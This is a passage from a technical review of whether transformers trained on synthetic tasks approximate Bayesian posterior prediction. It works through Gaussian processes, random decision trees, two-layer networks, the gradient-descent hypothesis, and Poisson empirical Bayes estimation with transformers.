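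Part of the gap may come from noise. The reference Gaussian process restricts its noise variance to between 0.00001 and 0.001, while the network must infer the noise level. On a very smooth, noise-free function, 20 examples allow extremely narrow predictions, and if the network's predictions still allow for some noise, its intervals will be too wide. A prediction with the correct mean and a standard deviation 20 times too large loses 2.5 nats.

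But noise cannot be the whole explanation, because rescaling the inputs helps. Dividing the inputs by $s$ divides the length scale by $s$ and leaves the outputs unchanged. Younger and colleagues estimate the length scale from the examples and rescale the inputs to bring it close to 0.1385. For a length scale of 1.5, full correction would shrink the domain to about an eleventh of its original width. In two dimensions, rescaling improves the network's optimisation at the longest length scales, even when the researchers use the true length scale instead of an estimate. An exact average with a broad prior should gain little from rescaling, so the improvement suggests that the network infers long length scales poorly. Some of the improvement may instead come from the random points that the method evaluates after repeated failures.

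For short length scales, the method also restricts the search to a small region and moves that region after repeated failures. Younger and colleagues do not separate the effects of these steps from the effect of rescaling, so the improvement at short length scales is weaker evidence about the prior.

Ordinary Gaussian processes also depend on their length-scale prior. *Influence of Prior Distributions on Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Inference* (2025) compares priors from widely used software and finds that predictive accuracy is highly sensitive to the choice. Unlike with an ordinary transformer, however, a user can replace a Gaussian process's prior without retraining. *Amortized Probabilistic Conditioning for Optimization, Simulation and Inference* (2024) gives transformers similar flexibility by making a prior over chosen unknowns part of the input. With such a network, one could keep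 the prompt fixed, vary only the prior over length scales, and check whether the predictions change as much as they would under exact averaging over length scales.

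## Decision trees, small neural networks and count data

For decision trees and small neural networks, Garg and colleagues compared the transformer only with practical algorithms. Researchers working on count data used an oracle, a predictor that is given information the model has to infer. An algorithm's error may be well above the exact Bayes error, and an oracle's is below it, so neither comparison shows how far the model is from the posterior mean. However, one can estimate the exact Bayes error for the trees and networks.

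### Random decision trees

Garg and colleagues sample decision trees with four levels of binary splits and 16 leaves. Each of the 15 branching points tests whether one of the 20 input coordinates, picked at random, is positive. Each leaf's value is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the tree returns that value without noise for every input that reaches the leaf.

The table gives errors with 100 examples, scaled so that always predicting zero gives an error of 1. Greedy learning builds one tree by repeatedly choosing the split that most reduces the variance of the outputs. Boosting adds up many trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

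| Method | Error from raw inputs | Error from signs only |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy tree learning | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Boosting | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Transformer | 0.12 | not tested |

The transformer should outperform the other methods here because only it has learned the task prior, including that every threshold is zero, every tree has four levels and the outputs have no noise. Giving boosting only the signs of the inputs, which amounts to supplying the thresholds, closes about 60% of its gap to the transformer.

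Greedy learning also relies on a weak signal. The true first question reduces the variance by only 1/16 on average. With 100 examples, the best of 19 irrelevant coordinates reduces it by about 0.04 by chance.

The exact Bayes predictor can use a much stronger signal, because two examples from the same leaf have identical outputs and two from different leaves almost surely do not. If two examples with output 0.7 differ in the sign of coordinate 5, the tree's first split cannot be on coordinate 5. A tree fits the prompt if it puts examples in the same leaf exactly when their outputs are equal, and all such trees are equally probable.

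There are about $3\times10^{19}$ possible trees, but one can count those that fit without listing them. Let $C_h(S)$ be the number of trees with $h$ levels that sort a set $S$ of examples correctly. Then

$$C_h(S)=\sum_j C_{h-1}(S_j^+)\,C_{h-1}(S_j^-)$$

where $S_j^+$ and $S_j^-$ are the examples with positive and negative values of coordinate $j$, and the sum skips any coordinate that separates two equal outputs. At a leaf, $C_0(S)$ is 1 if all outputs in $S$ are equal and 0 otherwise. To find the probability that the query has a particular output, one adds the query to the prompt with that output and counts again. Each count needs at most $40^4$, or about 2.6 million, checks at the leaves.

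With 100 examples, the error of the exact posterior mean is probably below 0.02. Each of the eight lowest branching points receives about 12 examples, and a wrong coordinate sorts $n$ examples correctly with probability about $2^{-(n-1)}$, so on average 0.06 wrong candidates remain per branching point. Most of the transformer's error of 0.12 is therefore avoidable, and its predictions typically differ from the posterior mean by about a third of the typical output size. Limited precision is a less plausible explanation than it was for sign vectors, because even the closest two of the 16 leaf values typically differ by about 0.01.

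Garg and colleagues suggest that researchers might extract a new, sample-efficient algorithm from the trained transformer. For trees this small, an algorithm based on counting is already more accurate than the transformer's. But each extra level multiplies the computation it needs by 40, so a fast approximation could still be useful for deeper trees.

### Two-layer networks

In another experiment, Garg and colleagues draw random networks with 20 inputs and 100 hidden units:

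$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{100}\alpha_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^\top x),\qquad \alpha_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\tfrac{2}{100}),\quad w_i\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

The baseline is a new network of the same form, trained on each prompt with 5,000 steps of Adam, a variant of gradient descent. With 100 examples, the transformer and the baseline both have an error of 0.17.

This could mean that the transformer trains a small network internally, but the task prior offers a simpler explanation. For any number of hidden units, the covariance of the function's values at two inputs is

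$$\kappa(x,x')=\frac{\|x\|\,\|x'\|}{\pi}\big(\sin\varphi+(\pi-\varphi)\cos\varphi\big)$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the inputs. The Gaussian process with this kernel gives the best predictor that is linear in the outputs, so the exact Bayes error cannot be higher than its error. The two are probably close, because a sum of 100 independent terms is nearly Gaussian. A standard approximation for learning curves puts the Gaussian process's error at about 0.16 with 100 examples. The transformer and the trained network therefore perform alike at a point where both are near the Bayes-optimal error.

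Garg and colleagues also tested the transformer on linear functions, which were not among its training tasks, and it predicted them fairly well. The same calculation helps explain this. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)=u/2+|u|/2$, half the variance of a random network comes from a linear function, so training on such networks also prepares the model to predict linear functions.

| Examples | Transformer | Network trained on the prompt | Gaussian process (estimate) |
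|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.006 |

Least squares would have no error with 20 or more examples. The transformer improves much more slowly, as expected if it still allows for the nonlinear half of its prior. A direct test would be to compute the Gaussian-process prediction for each prompt, which requires solving only 100 equations, and compare it with the transformer's.

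### Gradient descent as approximate Bayesian inference

To Panwar and colleagues, the network result appears to deviate from Bayesian prediction, as does the finding that shallow transformers resemble gradient descent on linear regression. They propose that a transformer appears to run gradient descent because this is the best approximation to Bayesian inference that its capacity allows. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) similarly treats gradient steps as ways of implementing the Bayesian predictor.

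The hypothesis holds for one layer of attention without softmax. *Provable In-Context Learning of Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (2025) cites a 2023 paper whose title announces a proof that one gradient step is optimal for such a layer. The reason is easy to see for standard normal inputs and weights. The layer can use the examples only through the sum $\sum_i y_ix_i$, which is also the direction of the first gradient step from zero. With the best step size, $1/(k+d+1)$, the error is

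$$\frac{d+1}{k+d+1}$$

or 0.68 for 10 examples in 20 dimensions, compared with 0.50 for the exact Bayes predictor. But this layer could hardly do anything other than take a gradient step. A standard transformer has more options, so the proof says little about which one it would choose.

Panwar and colleagues' other evidence is weaker. They point out that gradient descent reaches the global optimum of a convex problem and that more layers allow more steps. This argument works only if the optimum is the posterior mean, which is true of least squares under a Gaussian prior but not of Lasso under a sparse one. Transformers may also use a different iterative method, since earlier work on linear regression reported that they have second-order convergence, which is faster than gradient descent.

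They also cite Mingard and colleagues (2021), who compared networks trained by gradient descent with a Bayesian posterior estimated from Gaussian processes. According to *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), that work found the posterior to be a good first-order guide to which functions training finds, with smaller differences due to training settings. But a trained network would then resemble a random draw from the posterior, and the expected squared error of a draw is twice that of the posterior mean. In Garg and colleagues' task, a draw's error would be about 0.31, well above the trained network's 0.17.

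There is also a rival account of what small models do. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, train transformers on random sequences of 16 symbols. Each symbol stands for a pair of values that evolve independently, but the table linking pairs to symbols is hidden and changes from sequence to sequence. The authors measure the extra loss, in bits per symbol, compared with a predictor that knows everything about the sequence:

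| Predictor | Extra loss after 1,024 symbols |
|---|---|
| Two-layer transformers | 0.143 and 0.134 |
| Bayes predictor that ignores the pairs | 0.124 |
| Eight-layer transformers | 0.040 and 0.040 |
| Exact Bayes predictor | 0.038 |

The small models perform roughly like a Bayesian predictor with a simpler prior, so gradient descent isn't needed to explain their performance. The eight-layer models also trained for longer, which may account for part of the improvement.

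The phrase "within its capacity" makes the hypothesis hard to refute unless one fixes the architecture and names the alternatives. A good test would use target networks with very few hidden units, for which the posterior is far from Gaussian. Gradient descent would then converge to one network that fits the prompt, while the posterior mean would average over several quite different ones. If Panwar and colleagues are right, small transformers' predictions on such prompts should be closer to those of gradient descent, and larger transformers' predictions should move towards the posterior mean. The small transformers should also do at least as well as any other procedure that fits in the same architecture, though this is harder to check.

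Many of the methods needed already exist. Müller and colleagues trained prior-data fitted networks on random neural networks with as few as five hidden units and three inputs. They used log loss to compare the predictions with those from the NUTS sampler and from variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior. Their networks approximated the posterior predictive distribution orders of magnitude faster than either method. In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?*, Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) have a transformer produce samples from the posterior itself. For generalised linear models and latent factor models, these samples are similar in quality to those from standard Monte Carlo methods.

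Decision trees are a harder case for the hypothesis. The choice of coordinate at each branching point is discrete, so there is no obvious gradient to follow. Panwar and colleagues acknowledge that the link between gradient descent and Bayesian inference is unclear for decision trees.

### Counts and regret against an oracle

*Solving Empirical Bayes via Transformers* (Teh, Jabbour and Polyanskiy, 2025) studies a problem without input-output pairs. Means $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n$ come from an unknown distribution $\pi$, and each count $X_i$ comes from a Poisson distribution with mean $\theta_i$. The task is to estimate every $\theta_i$ from the counts. A typical application is estimating hockey players' scoring ability from their goals in one season.

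An oracle that knows $\pi$ would use the posterior mean,

$$\theta_\pi(x)=(x+1)\,\frac{f_\pi(x+1)}{f_\pi(x)}$$

where $f_\pi(x)$ is the overall probability of a count of $x$. Suppose the means are 1 or 5 with equal probability. A count of 2 then has probability 0.134 and a count of 3 has probability 0.101, so the oracle's estimate for a count of 2 is 2.26. Its average squared error is 1.24. Using each count as its own estimate gives an error of 3. The difference, 1.76, is the regret of that simple rule.

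No estimator can have a lower average error than the oracle, but zero regret is not a realistic target, because even the exact Bayes predictor has to infer $\pi$ from the counts. Let $m_i$ be the exact posterior mean of $\theta_i$ given all the counts, under the distribution from which the training process draws $\pi$. On data from that process, the regret of an estimate $\hat\theta_i$ splits into two parts:

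$$\mathbb E\big(\hat\theta_i-\theta_\pi(X_i)\big)^2=\mathbb E\big(\hat\theta_i-m_i\big)^2+\mathbb E\big(m_i-\theta_\pi(X_i)\big)^2$$

The first part is the distance from the exact Bayes predictor, and the second is the unavoidable extra loss from not knowing $\pi$. Feder and Urbanke report the two separately for log loss, but Teh and colleagues measure only the total.

Two classical estimators approximate the oracle. Robbins' estimator replaces $f_\pi(x+1)/f_\pi(x)$ with the ratio of observed frequencies, which makes it unstable. If a sample has four 2s and five 3s, the estimate for a count of 2 is 3.75, but if the sample has no 3s, the estimate is zero. The nonparametric maximum likelihood estimator (NPMLE) first finds the distribution of means that makes the observed counts most probable, then applies the oracle's formula to that distribution.

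Teh and colleagues train transformers with 18 and 24 layers but only about 25,600 parameters. Each training sample has 512 counts, whose means lie between 0 and 50 and are drawn from a random distribution in one of two broad families. At that length, both models have lower regret than NPMLE on one training family, the distributions generated by small random neural networks, and on two kinds of distribution absent from training. They are also about 100 times as fast. On one of those two kinds, which puts random weights on an evenly spaced grid, their regret is at most half of NPMLE's. But with 2,048 counts, NPMLE does better on the distribution that is hardest for the oracle, and the transformers lose their advantage on the network-generated distributions.

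There is no oracle for real data, so the next table shows how much each method reduces root-mean-square prediction error compared with using the raw counts.

| Data | NPMLE | 18 layers | 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hockey goals, all players | 3.24% | 3.51% | 3.46% |
| Hockey goals, defenders | 6.48% | 7.25% | 7.41% |
| Baseball batting | 4.30% | 4.45% | 4.58% |
| Word counts in books | 10.82% | 10.38% | 11.43% |

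The gains over NPMLE are small. For all hockey players together they could be due to chance, and on word counts the 18-layer model does worse. *Poisson Empirical Bayes via Gamma-Smoothed Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood* (2026) proposes a newer, smoothed NPMLE, which these tests did not include.

Teh and colleagues test whether the transformers imitate a classical method by training small readouts on each layer. One readout target is how often a count occurs in the sample, which Robbins' estimator uses, and the other is the probability that NPMLE assigns to that count. Both become harder to recover in deeper layers, and they conclude that the transformers work differently from either estimator.

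The conclusion is probably right, but the readouts are weak evidence for it. A network could compute frequencies early and discard them after use. The paper's construction of Robbins' estimator stores only a ratio of frequencies, and a readout could not recover the frequencies from that ratio. A transformer that ran this construction exactly could therefore fail the test. The difference in accuracy is better evidence, especially against Robbins' estimator, which does worse than the raw counts on every real dataset.

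### Why one training prior works for many

It may seem odd that a model trained on one family of distributions does well on others. Cannella, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Universal priors*, explain it through the exact Bayes predictor. They construct a simple training prior that first draws a handful of possible means uniformly between 0 and a maximum $A$, then gives them random weights. The number of possible means grows slightly more slowly than $\log n$. For every distribution of means on that range, the exact Bayes predictor under this prior has regret of at most

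$$C\,\frac{\log^3 n}{n\,(\log\log n)^2}$$

where $C$ depends on $A$. This is within a factor of $\log n$ of the best possible worst-case rate.

The proof relies on posterior contraction, the tendency of a posterior to concentrate near the truth as data accumulate. For each count, the Bayes predictor uses the other counts to estimate the distribution of means, then applies the oracle's formula to that estimate. This works if the training prior puts enough probability near every possible distribution, where two distributions are near each other if they produce similar counts. Poisson noise blurs the means so much that a distribution on a few well-placed values can produce counts similar to those from even a smooth distribution, so this simple training prior is enough.

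The theorem concerns the exact Bayes predictor, so it applies to a transformer only if the transformer comes close to that predictor. Cannella and colleagues check this with training priors that contain 2, 5 or 10 possible distributions, for which they can compute the exact predictions. The transformer's squared distance from the exact predictor is small compared with the predictor's own regret. The earlier work didn't make this direct comparison. However, Cannella and colleagues deliberately chose distributions that give the exact predictor substantial regret, which makes the distance look smaller. Their priors are also much simpler than those used to train the practical models.

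The theory also explains why NPMLE catches up on long samples. The estimates of a transformer with softmax attention and no positional encoding depend only on the proportions of the different counts, so repeating the whole sample four times would leave them unchanged. A model trained on 512 counts should therefore treat 2,048 counts as only 512 counts' worth of evidence. In Bayesian terms, it raises the likelihood to the power 1/4, so evidence that should give odds of 16 to 1 between two distributions gives only 2 to 1.

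Cannella and colleagues tested this prediction by comparing transformers with Bayes predictors that raise the likelihood to different powers. The transformers most closely matched the predictor with a power near the training length divided by the test length. On samples longer than those in training, the transformer therefore departs from the exact posterior in a way that can be predicted from its architecture.
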